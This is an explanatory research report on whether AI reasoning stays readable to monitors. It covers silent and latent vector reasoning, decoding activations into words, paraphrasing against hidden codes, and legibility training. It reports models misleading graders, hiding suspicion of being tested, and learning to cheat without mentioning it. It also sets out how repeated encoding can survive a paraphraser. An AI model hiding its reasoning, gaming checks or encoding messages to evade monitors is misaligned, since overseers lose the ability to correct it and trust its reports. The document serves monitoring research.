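In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models scored low on the ability to control their reasoning, between 0.1% and 15.4%. OpenAI found this reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning would have trouble disguising it. But some models can still withhold reasoning from a monitor.

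The November findings are compatible with OpenAI's earlier conclusion that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, because the two studies measured different things. Guan and colleagues measured how well monitors performed, while Wang, Low and colleagues measured abilities that could make monitoring fail. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning, and one that can alter its reasoning may never do so unprompted. The proxies therefore show what a model could leave out of its text, but a developer would still need the direct tests to see what it does leave out.

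#### Perplexity and silent reasoning

The link with pretraining concerns perplexity, a measure of how well a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. A base model is one that has completed pretraining but not the later stages. Its log-perplexity, also called loss, is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_N]

where N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. Better prediction means lower perplexity.

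Lower perplexity could plausibly increase silent reasoning because, as Ruan and colleagues observed, published text often leaves out the thinking behind it. Suppose a web page states the car problem and immediately gives the answer, 120 km. A model can predict "120" reliably only if it has memorised the page or can do the calculation in its layers before that token. Pretraining on many such pages rewards the model for solving problems without written steps.

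draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence that the two are strongly correlated. Models built on base models with lower perplexity could do more without a chain of thought. The post measures this ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. According to *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a summary on the AI-written news site Barlark, the post estimates that an internal OpenAI model can complete tasks of about 25 minutes with no visible reasoning. The uncertainty is wide, from 15 to 50 minutes, and the post expects hour-long tasks by 2027 if the trend continues.

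The trend matters more now because perplexity is falling faster. In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed perplexity as a shared measure for comparing developers and setting safety standards. The figures cover 13 models, tested on held-out text from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then.

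To illustrate with an invented conversion rate, if each fall of 0.1 in log-perplexity doubled the no-CoT time horizon, the horizon would take about four and a half years to double at the old pace and under eight months at the new one.

This correlation can't show how much of the increase in silent reasoning comes from better prediction alone. Newer models tend to be larger, to have better data and to receive more training after pretraining, and any of these could increase silent reasoning while perplexity falls. Perplexity on one company's code may also be a poor guide to reasoning about other subjects.

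Architecture seems to have a separate effect. According to Barlark's summary, GPT-6 Astra scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the post's trend for earlier models on one test of what models can do without a chain of thought, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 8 above it on another. OpenAI's own trend line includes Astra, which makes the model look less unusual. Extra loops through the layers could explain the jump, but so could other changes OpenAI probably made between models.

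Much of this change would not show up in opaque serial depth, the limit on hidden sequential computation, because a better-trained model can do more useful work within the same depth.

#### Astra and the British tests

Astra is also the clearest public case of a leading developer acknowledging a loss of monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an online commentary, quotes the model's system card (the safety report published with it), in which OpenAI says it takes the decrease in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability "very seriously". OpenAI describes monitoring as a source of visibility and an extra layer of protection, and says the main way to prevent harm in a large public release is for the model itself to be aligned, with no harmful aims to detect. The commentary accepts much of this but argues that OpenAI plays down how much monitorability has been lost.

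Constantin reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that outside researchers had already argued over how much of Astra's reasoning still appears in text. OpenAI reportedly kept a chain of thought in natural language, so overseers probably lose sight of the reasoning more because it is not written down than because it is written in a code they can't read.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) also reports a decline, based on tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran on leading models before their release. Many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected when it warned of such a decline in May.

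### Gains early in training

Some evidence points the other way. For example, monitorability rose early in OpenAI's two reinforcement learning runs. This may be because a model first learns to reason at greater length and to use its written steps, which gives a monitor more to read.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examined whether monitorability improves automatically during reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. It used OpenAI's metric, with a Qwen model as the monitor, and counted only tests in which an intervention changed the tested model's output at least 5% of the time. Monitorability improved in only some cases, and the gains depended strongly on the training data. Diverse data and examples of following instructions were important.

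Monitorability also didn't rise reliably with reasoning ability. The paper attributes the gains in monitorability mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, with little sign that the model's answers came to depend more on its written reasoning. If so, a model could become easier to monitor for a while without having any greater need to reason in writing. Those gains would offer little protection once the model could do the same work without writing out its reasoning.

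Scores are also hard to interpret when an intervention barely affects a model. In OpenAI's o3 run, the score on one test fell as the intervention's effect shrank towards zero, so the fall may have been mostly noise. Guan and colleagues added a filter for such cases when they released most of their test data in April 2026. Small changes in the older results need similar caution.

### Was readable reasoning ever faithful?

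One could object that overseers have less to lose than these results suggest, because a readable chain of thought is not a full record of the model's thinking. A model can copy an answer, as in the car problem with an answer key, and then write out algebra it didn't use to choose that answer. A monitor that trusts the algebra will be wrong about how the model got its answer. An unreadable notation would at least not give the monitor false confidence.

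Guan and colleagues answer that all evidence about a model is partial, including its actions. A monitor needs evidence that predicts behaviour, and in their tests the chain of thought predicted it much better than actions and answers did. Overseers who lose the chain of thought will therefore miss more misconduct, even if it leaves out or misstates some of the model's reasons.

Another reply is that transformers have to write down intermediate results when a task needs more sequential steps than one forward pass allows. Korbak, in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, recalls that ten years earlier researchers expected advanced agents to reason entirely in vectors instead, which would have left people with only the agents' behaviour to examine. The algebra in the copied answer could be false because the model didn't need it, but when a problem is too long to solve in one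 forward pass, the model needs at least some of its written steps, so they are harder to fake.

The failures in OpenAI's tests fit this account. Agreeing with a user or lying about a broken tool takes little reasoning, and monitors often missed it. Planning a long act of sabotage would take much more reasoning, so signs of it should be more likely to appear in the text. Korbak and colleagues accept that monitoring will miss some misbehaviour and recommend using it alongside other safety methods.

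The reply becomes weaker as models improve. If a model can do 25 minutes of human work without writing out its reasoning, any misconduct that a person could plan in less time may leave no trace in the reasoning it does write.

A model that has to write down its intermediate results doesn't have to write them in English. It can use abstract tokens, which a monitor may be unable to read. With vector feedback, even the hardest tasks no longer force the model to put its reasoning into text.

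## Can an invented notation be translated back into words?

An invented notation can be partly translated back into words. Researchers have recovered much of the arithmetic from the vectors of small latent reasoning models, and newer decoders produce fluent English descriptions of leading models' internal states. But the small models learned from written solutions, which probably kept their vectors close to words. The decoders' descriptions contain many false details, and checking a translation is now harder than producing one.

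### Matching vectors to words

The simplest method needs no extra training. At the end of an ordinary forward pass, the model compares its top-layer vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the closest matches become the most likely next tokens. Researchers can make the same comparison with a latent vector that would otherwise never become text. This technique, the logit lens, lists the k best matches for a vector h:

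top_k(W_U × norm(h))

Here norm rescales the vector, and W_U is the matrix of stored token vectors.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) applied it to Coconut and CODI, the two vector-feedback methods described earlier, using versions built on GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They first ended the latent reasoning early to see whether the answers changed. On the logic puzzles in ProntoQA and ProsQA, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent vectors. Models that reasoned in words needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning to settle on an answer. Translating the latent vectors on these puzzles would therefore explain little about the answers.

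The vectors did matter for school-level arithmetic. In one problem, the task is to find the total time someone spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The best matches for two of Coconut's vectors were 30 and 40, and the total, 70, appeared at a later position. To test this on more problems, the researchers had a program search the ten best matches at each position for every number in a known solution, in a workable order. When the program could also use numbers from the question, it found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model, and for 24% to 36% of wrong ones. It found solutions to unrelated problems only 2% to 8% of the time, so chance matches explain little of the result.

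An overseer would not normally have the solution in advance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried a program that doesn't need it. This second program takes the best-matching number at each vector, proposes a calculation that could have produced it, and tests the proposal by changing the problem. If "30" stands for 3 × 10, changing 3 crosswords to 4 should change the 30 to 40. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the program assembled a full solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three.

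### Does the answer depend on the decoded steps?

These checks do not show whether the model uses the decoded number to reach its answer, because changing the problem can change both the number and the answer even if the model never uses the number.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with a comparison model that went through Coconut's training stages with pause tokens in place of the vectors. Correct intermediate numbers appeared more often in this model than in CODI, yet it solved only 26.4% of the arithmetic problems, compared with CODI's 41.8%. Readable numbers are therefore a poor guide to how much the latent reasoning contributes. Removing the vectors cut accuracy on arithmetic from 35.7% to 7.7% in Coconut and from 41.8% to 25.6% in CODI, so the vectors did help, but this test doesn't show how.

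In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues came closer by swapping vectors between problems. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and then each member recruits 2 more. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. A CODI model stored the first result in its third vector and the second in its fifth. Replacing either vector with an average from other problems with the same intermediate result did not change accuracy, but using an average from problems with different results reduced it. If the fifth vector represents 16, replacing it with one that represents 20 should change the answer to 28. Such swaps produced the predicted answer much more often than random vectors did, but still in a minority of cases, perhaps because the model could also work from the question.

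Whether a model uses its latent steps can also change during training. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) tested successive saved versions of Coconut and CODI. They changed one fact in each of 405 ProsQA puzzles so that the other option became correct, and confirmed this with a search program. They then measured how often a model that had solved the original puzzle switched its answer.

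During one part of Coconut's training, accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the share of correct answers that followed the edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. In the versions with the best validation scores, that share was 72.5% for a model reasoning in words, 16.6% for Coconut and 3.8% for CODI. Late in training, accuracy was 97% after edits that left the answer the same and 21% after edits that changed it, so the edits had not simply confused the models.

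Jin and colleagues also replaced all the latent vectors with random noise. By the end of training on ProsQA, this rarely changed the GPT-2 models' answers. On GSM8K problems, the noise's effect grew during training when a Coconut model had to produce a number, but shrank when a separately trained one had to choose between two options. A translator might therefore find useful reasoning in the first model's latent vectors and almost none in the second's, even though the problems are the same.

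The loss came when training removed the written steps, and delaying that stage by six passes through the data delayed the loss by the same amount. When each vector also had to predict the first token of the concept it replaced, accuracy was higher, and the share of answers that followed the edit ended at 30% instead of 10%, still far below the share for reasoning in words.

### Training a model to describe vectors

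A list of single words poorly describes something like a suspicion about the user, so researchers train language models to take another model's internal vectors, or activations, as input and describe them in sentences. The describing model is usually a modified copy of the model under study, and it receives an activation where a word's embedding would normally go.

LatentQA, a method covered in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), trains the reader on activations paired with questions and correct answers. Researchers know the answers because they plant the information. For example, if an instruction tells the model to talk like a pirate, the reader is given the model's activations and must answer that the assistant is playing a pirate. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extended this approach to about a million examples, including exercises in predicting nearby text, and to models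 as large as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

This training works only where researchers already know what an activation should contain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement. In their method, developed at Anthropic, one model turns an activation h into a short English text, and a second model sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation as ĥ. Reinforcement learning rewards the first model for texts that allow an accurate reconstruction. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

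FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many examples. Always guessing h̄ scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Translators for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score does not require the text to be English, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. In early runs without this step, some translators' scores for accurate translation rose while their output degenerated into another garbled, unreadable notation.

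Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The translations suggested that it had assumed the user was a Russian speaker long before it replied, and investigators later found faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview broke an instruction not to use macros, then added a line of code stating that it had used none. The translations described this line as a way to mislead a grader, an aim the model never mentioned in its output.

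The translators also picked up signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced the suspicion. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar benefit with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. For nearly every way of asking, the model identified traits such as a writer's age group or native language better from translations of its activations than from the writing itself.

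### Compiling a dictionary of symbols

Ramji and colleagues' abstract tokens have no decoder, but they are separate, repeatable units, so researchers could try to compile a dictionary of them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) draws on the philosopher David Lewis's account of signals, in which a signal means only what its sender and receiver have settled on using it for. On this account, researchers would have to compile the dictionary by studying how the model uses each token.

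Researchers could start by collecting thousands of problems, along with the strings the model wrote for them and ordinary written solutions. Suppose a fifth of the problems require subtraction, and the symbol BB appears in the strings for 80% of those and 4% of the rest. A problem whose string contains BB then has an 83% chance of requiring subtraction, so "subtract" is a reasonable first translation. The researchers would next check that translation on new kinds of problems, because BB might instead mark something that often accompanies subtraction, such as a mention of time.

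A substitution test could show whether the model uses the symbol that way. In the car problem, BB might mean subtracting the half-hour rest from the four hours. If researchers replace it with a symbol they believe means "add", the driving time should change from 3.5 to 4.5 hours, and the answer from 120 km to about 154 km. Getting 154 km would be much better evidence than getting some other wrong answer, since any unfamiliar string might confuse the model. If the answer stays at 120 km, the entry may be wrong, or the model may have worked out the subtraction directly from the question.

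A fixed dictionary fails when a symbol's meaning depends on its context. If BB means "subtract" after A but "divide" after G, and both uses are equally common, any single entry for BB is wrong half the time. Listing meanings by context quickly requires a lot of data. An alphabet of 64 symbols has 4,096 possible pairs and 262,144 possible triples. Collecting 50 examples of every triple would take at least 13 million symbols, or about a million strings as long as the one for the car problem, and far more if some triples are rare.

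Even that would not be enough if some symbols work like pronouns. A symbol that means "the result just found" stands for a different number in each problem, so a translator has to follow the whole calculation. A dictionary also covers only what the choice of symbols conveys, so researchers would need an activation decoder to read anything stored in the vectors at the symbols' positions.

### Testing a translation

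A translator trained on good English will usually produce good English, whether or not its translation of the vector is accurate. Researchers can check the content in several ways, but a false translation can pass most of these checks.

| Test | What it measures | How a false translation can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next step | Whether the translation helps forecast what the model does next | The topic or surrounding text may be enough to guess from |
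| Rebuild the vector | Whether a second model can recover the original from the words | The two models may share a private code |
| Edit the translation | Whether changing a claim changes behaviour as expected | The edit may push the model towards a word it happens to contain |
| Pick the true account | Whether a reader can tell the truth from similar falsehoods | Mostly by luck, but researchers must already know the truth |

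Some translators are already trained partly on prediction. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), 5% of the training examples ask for the next step in the chain of thought. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that a translator can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. If the text contains "4 − 0.5 =", the translator can predict 3.5 without knowing what the model was thinking.

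Denamganaï proves that high reconstruction scores can't guarantee that the text means what it appears to say. If the first model swaps the words "honest" and "deceptive" and the second model learns to undo the swap, every score stays the same, but a person who takes the text at face value will misread both words every time.

In an experiment close to this case, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares two translators for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one trained in the usual way and one that started from deliberately false descriptions. They reached nearly equal scores, 0.70 and 0.68, although only 0.7% of the second translator's claims about the text were plausible. Most of the score may come from the end of each description, which usually names the last token correctly. The ordinary translator was also unreliable, and its share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%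 during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's translator for Opus 4.6 did better, with 64% of its claims about themes plausible, but only 24% of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read translations for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur at several positions.

Editing a translation can provide causal evidence of whether it is accurate. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, a translation of its activation suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the translation to refer to a mouse, converted both versions into vectors, and added the difference between them to the activation. The rhyme changed about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". But the added vector might simply have made the model more likely to say "mouse".

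A second edit avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but gave it a line of code that rewarded even ones, and it usually chose an even number. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the translation and steered the model in the same way. This made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. The edit did not specify which number to choose, so it probably altered something like the model's belief about the reward. Each such test supports only the part of the translation that the researchers edited, and the rest may still be false.

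Denamganaï's own test is closest to what an overseer needs. A reader has to pick the true account of a conversation from a set in which the others have one or two details changed. Scores run from 0% for guessing to 100% for perfect accuracy, so if guessing were right 25% of the time, a score of 12% would mean being right 34% of the time. A language model reading the translations scored 12% for a Qwen model and about 25% for a Gemma model. The same reader scored 92% to 100% with the conversation itself. Other readers of the Qwen translations were much better at recognising which conversation a description came from, scoring 58% to 74%. The translations conveyed the general subject but lost most of the details that distinguished a true account from a false one.

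### Concepts without a word

An invented word can be easy to translate even when English has no word for it. "Braid" in the car problem has no exact equivalent, but one sentence explains it. Translation is harder when a concept's definition relies on other unnamed concepts. A translator could then give the nearest familiar idea, which would mislead the reader, or leave the concept out.

Reconstruction scores may not reveal what a translation omits. A score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variation unexplained, which might be noise or might contain concepts the translator can't express. A concept could also determine the model's behaviour while accounting for only a thousandth of the variation, so omitting it would hardly change the score. In one of Denamganaï's tests, a hint in the question had sometimes caused the model's answer. A probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, could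 detect this, but the translations never mentioned the hint. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a concept being present in an activation and an oracle being able to put it into words.

Overseers can use a probe without having a name for what it detects. But they would need labelled cases to train one that detects sabotage, and they could not learn the model's reasons from an alarm.

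### Will this work on larger models?

The results for latent reasoning come from models with about 100 million to 1 billion parameters, and they don't all hold across that range. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model, the share of solutions they could verify changed by at most 8 percentage points for CODI but fell by up to 49 percentage points for Coconut.

A model's training may matter more than its size. Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions, which encourages their vectors to follow the same steps. In *Latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on CODI*, translators trained on ordinary text tokens translated CODI's vectors better than ones trained on the vectors themselves, which suggests the vectors stay close to words. Cywinski and colleagues expect models that learn latent reasoning through reinforcement learning alone, without a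 teacher that reasons in words, to develop more alien representations. Dilgren and Wiegreffe have a similar concern about models that learn it during pretraining.

Anthropic's results show that activation decoders can be useful on a leading model, Opus 4.6, but that model reasons in English. It constantly reads and writes words, and the translator starts as a copy of it. A large model that had reasoned mainly in vectors since early training would be a much harder test. Slight changes to a model during training are a smaller worry. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a translator still reconstructed activations well after light fine-tuning of the original model.

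The computation required is another limit. Anthropic's translator writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so translating 1,000 latent vectors would take about 500,000 tokens. If those vectors had replaced 5,000 tokens of written reasoning, the translation would be 100 times as long as the text it was meant to recover. Overseers could translate a sample instead, but they might miss the important part. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the researchers translated 50 positions from each response. The model said outright that it suspected a test more often than the researchers detected that suspicion in the translations.

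## Can training keep the notation readable, and at what cost?

Developers can reward ordinary language, choose readable examples for the model to imitate, have a second model rewrite the reasoning, or test whether a weaker model can check it. Reported accuracy losses range from almost nothing to more than 30 points. Most of these methods control how the reasoning looks or whether it supports the answer, and none guarantees that the text shows how the model reached the answer.

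The cost of readability is the performance a developer gives up, at equal computation, to keep the reasoning readable:

cost(C) = A_free(C) − A_readable(C)

A_free(C) is the accuracy a developer can get from computation C with no constraint on the reasoning, and A_readable(C) is the accuracy when the reasoning must stay readable. If these are 84% and 81%, requiring readability lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points. The comparison has to use equal computation because a readable model that writes ten times as much text might match the other model's accuracy but be far more expensive to run.

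### Rewarding a consistent language

When DeepSeek trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, it added a language-consistency reward. After each rollout, the software computes

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

and adds the result to the other rewards. Leaving aside the format reward, a correct attempt with 60% of its words in English would score 1.6, and a wrong attempt entirely in English would score 1.0. Correctness therefore usually matters more. But if all 16 attempts at a problem are correct, only the language reward separates them. As with ORION's bonus for brevity, the pressure is therefore strongest on problems the model already solves.

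*DeepSeek-R1* reports a test of this reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model's language became steadily less consistent during training. The reward kept it consistent, with comparable scores in mathematics and slightly lower scores in coding. Other developers have since trained Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1 with a similar reward to stop them from switching languages, according to *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026).

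Accuracy can fall further when the required language isn't the one a model reasons in best. In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025), researchers forced an English-centred model to reason in other languages. In languages with plenty of training text, accuracy usually stayed within one or two points, but the strategy that made the model comply nearly every time gave the worst accuracy. In *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025), training on just 100 to 250 examples made models much more likely to reason in the user's language, but markedly reduced their accuracy. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) reports that a language-consistency reward also lowered accuracy, especially in languages with little training text.

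Enforcing English may therefore do little harm to performance only because current models already reason well in it. If a model became more skilled in a private notation than in English, the same reward might reduce its performance much more.

The reward also checks only what language the words are in. The drifted shorthand for the car problem, with its "braid" and "harbor", consists of English words and numbers, so it could receive nearly the full reward and still mislead anyone who reads it.

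### Starting from readable examples

DeepSeek also trained R1 to imitate thousands of solutions written in a conversational style before reinforcement learning began. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains that some of these came from R1-Zero, and that DeepSeek filtered them before human annotators corrected them. The general procedure is to generate solutions, discard the wrong or unreadable ones, rewrite the rest where necessary, and train a fresh model on the results.

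Creating the data for supervised training took about 5,000 GPU-hours, only 3% of the 147,000 that DeepSeek reports for R1-Zero and R1 together. The 5,000 GPU-hours don't include the annotators' time or the 101,000 GPU-hours spent training R1-Zero, which supplied some of the raw material for the data.

Starting with readable examples may not keep a model's reasoning readable. In DeepSeek's test, a 7-billion-parameter model learned from the same starting examples as R1, but its language still drifted without the consistency reward. An annotator who rewrites a solution to make it readable may also remove a lucky guess or an abandoned approach. A model that imitates the result learns to write a neat account, whether or not that account describes how it reached the answer.

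### Paraphrasing the reasoning during training

Another approach stops the model from relying on its exact choice of words:

1. The reasoning model writes some or all of its chain of thought.
2. A second model, which training does not update, rewrites the passage.
3. The reasoning model continues from the rewritten passage instead of its own.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the final answer as usual.

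Schulz explains that this could prevent drift because training favours wording that the paraphraser can understand. If the paraphraser doesn't understand "braid", it will probably lose the meaning, and the reasoning model will then fail more often. Paraphrasing may also scramble hidden codes. In the earlier example, a model hid the number 120 in seven choices between "so" and "thus". If the paraphraser picked between these words at random, the whole number would survive on average once in 128 attempts.

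A model could adapt to a less thorough paraphraser by repeating each part of its code. If the paraphraser swaps the two words only 20% of the time, the seven-part code survives 21% of the time. Repeating each part three times and taking the majority raises that to 46%, and five repetitions raise it to 66%. Schulz warns that a model trained alongside a paraphraser might learn codes that survive paraphrasing.

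One remedy is to train without the paraphraser and add it only when people use the model. If performance holds up once it is added, the model probably wasn't relying on encoded reasoning. Schulz suggests training with one paraphraser and deploying with a very different one if training without a paraphraser does lead to encoded reasoning. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) describes a third option, training the paraphraser to remove codewords while keeping the reasoning intact.

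Paraphrasing encourages a model to reason in words, but it can't make abstract tokens readable, because an ordinary paraphraser can't interpret them. It also adds computation. If the paraphraser is as large as the reasoning model and rewrites every passage at about the same length, the two models together generate about twice as many tokens, and the reasoning model must also process the rewritten text. A smaller paraphraser uses less computation but is more likely to garble a difficult step.

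### Rewards from a weaker reader

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI examined whether a large model could learn to write solutions that a much smaller one could check. They first trained a model on school-level mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging whether the solutions were right.

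The team then trained a large "prover" and a small "verifier" in alternating rounds:

1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, using examples from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for convincing wrong ones.
3. The new solutions, including the deceptive ones, go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

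In the most effective version, the software subtracts the group's average from each verifier score. Any solution that scores below average receives −1. An above-average helpful solution receives its adjusted score if it is correct and minus that score if it is wrong. Suppose four helpful solutions have adjusted scores of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and the first and third are correct. Their rewards are 1.5, −0.5, −1 and −1. The correct but unconvincing third solution receives a lower reward than the wrong but convincing second one. Kirchner and colleagues found it useful in practice to put being convincing ahead of being right in this way.

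By the end of training, the contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as the original model's, and the solutions were correct more often. But the prover remained less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Training worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining computation. With a much smaller verifier, training became unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

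In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the original legibility tax at about 20 points of accuracy (60% instead of 80%). They tried to avoid it by splitting the work between two models. The solver learns only to get the right answer, and the translator turns the solver's work into a solution that a small verifier can check.

| Model | Accuracy on school-level mathematics |
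|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The last figure may exaggerate the tax, because that model had no separate chain of thought to work in before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge this. They did not test the translations on human readers. The translator's near-perfect result also doesn't account for the computation used in translation, which the solver could have used to attempt the problem again.

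Both projects measure whether a reader can check an answer, not whether the reader can see how the solver or prover reached it. Kirchner and colleagues state that their idea of legibility ignores how the prover reasoned. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the solver's answer, as 99.8% did. If a solver found 120 km by trying one distance after another, and the translator presented a page of algebra ending in 120 km, that translation would count as faithful.

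A weaker reader may also miss gaps in a trace. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that each step can look coherent even when the trace skips critical reasoning that only a strong model could fill in.

### Searching in vectors, then writing a derivation

Some hybrids give up readability for part of the reasoning. In *LaTER*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model start each problem by reasoning in vectors, then switch to ordinary text. At each vector step, a small added network converts the top-layer vector into the next input. After the switch, the model can still draw on the cached vectors while it writes out a derivation.

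For training, a stronger model wrote a short "solution intuition" and a condensed derivation for each of about 70,000 problems. The number of vector steps averaged 41, roughly half the number of tokens in the intuition. The model being trained also learned when to stop the vector phase. The table gives accuracy in percent, with average token counts, including vector steps, in parentheses.

| Version | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
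|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, reasoning in words | 70.0 (15,730) | 93.4 (3,472) | 62.6 (6,301) |
| Trained on the same data without vectors | 73.3 (12,687) | 94.0 (3,014) | 61.1 (5,885) |
| LaTER | 80.0 (10,575) | 96.4 (2,541) | 63.1 (3,885) |

The middle row shows that some of the improvement comes from the condensed derivations. LaTER's remaining lead on AIME amounts to two of the 30 problems, so it could partly be luck, but LaTER uses fewer tokens on all three tests.

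The written derivation can show that an answer is right without showing how the model found it. In the car problem, the model might reach 120 km by some shortcut during the vector phase, and the algebra that follows would still be valid. Li and colleagues interpret the vector phase as broad exploration because the model's uncertainty tends to rise during it. They also plotted the internal vectors for one problem, but caution that the plot doesn't prove what the mechanism is.

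A more direct test would use a problem that can be solved well by either of two methods. Researchers could replace its vectors with vectors from a problem that clearly calls for the second method, then see whether the derivation switches to that method. If it did, the text would reflect at least part of the search.

A valid derivation may be all that a user needs for a mathematics problem, but an agent's overseer also needs to know what the agent considered doing. An agent might consider, during its vector phase, cheating by replacing the computer's clock, and then write an honest program with a sound justification. The overseer would not learn from that justification that the agent had considered cheating.

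### Limits on the design and the vocabulary

A developer can also restrict hidden reasoning before training starts by capping opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation with no readable step. A cap at twice the depth of an ordinary model would allow two passes through the layers but exclude LaTER, whose 41 vector steps increase the depth roughly 41-fold. The developer would give up any gains from the excluded designs, such as the few points that vector feedback added to the full-bandwidth transformer's scores. A cap also doesn't prevent shorthand from drifting, because drift doesn't add to the depth.

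A different limit is to require a declared shorthand, in which the model may use compact notation but every symbol has a published definition. ORION's Mentalese comes close, because Tanmay and colleagues define a valid trace as one that a program could execute. *Sketch-of-Thought* (2025) describes a lighter version that prompts models to write in conventional mathematical shorthand. In *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026), the system retrieves a written specification of operators and formatting rules for each kind of task before the model starts to reason.

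The loss of accuracy depends on the task, as ORION's results in mathematics showed. On three tests outside mathematics, the ORION version trained with a reward for correct answers alone averaged 33%, the same as the original model, while using 373 tokens instead of 5,484. But the original model scored only 24% on the law-school admission questions, where guessing would get about 20%, so the new format couldn't have lowered accuracy much on that test.

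Training also has to enforce the published definitions. During reinforcement learning, a program could reject any trace with an undefined symbol, then execute each step of the remaining traces to check that it follows. This would catch a model that used the operator SOLVE to mean something other than its definition, but not one that wrote a valid calculation and ignored it, or one that hid a message in its choice of variable names.

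A strict vocabulary might also lack terms for what overseers most want to read, such as a model's doubts and intentions. Mentalese, for example, has no operator for marking a step as arguably cheating. A declared shorthand for agents would need a way to record such things, perhaps as short comments in ordinary language.

### When better-looking reasoning is less truthful

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that strong direct training on the chain of thought, which rewards good reasoning and penalises bad reasoning, can teach a model to hide its intent while it continues to misbehave.

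Suppose an honest attempt at a hard coding task succeeds 20% of the time, while cheating always passes the tests. Passing earns 1 point, and a monitor deducts 1 point if the reasoning mentions cheating.

| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.2 |
| Cheating and writing about it | 0 |
| Cheating without writing about it | 1 |

With the penalty, honesty earns more reward than open cheating, but silent cheating earns the most. Honesty would earn the most only if the monitor also caught more than 80% of the silent cheating, presumably from the agent's actions.

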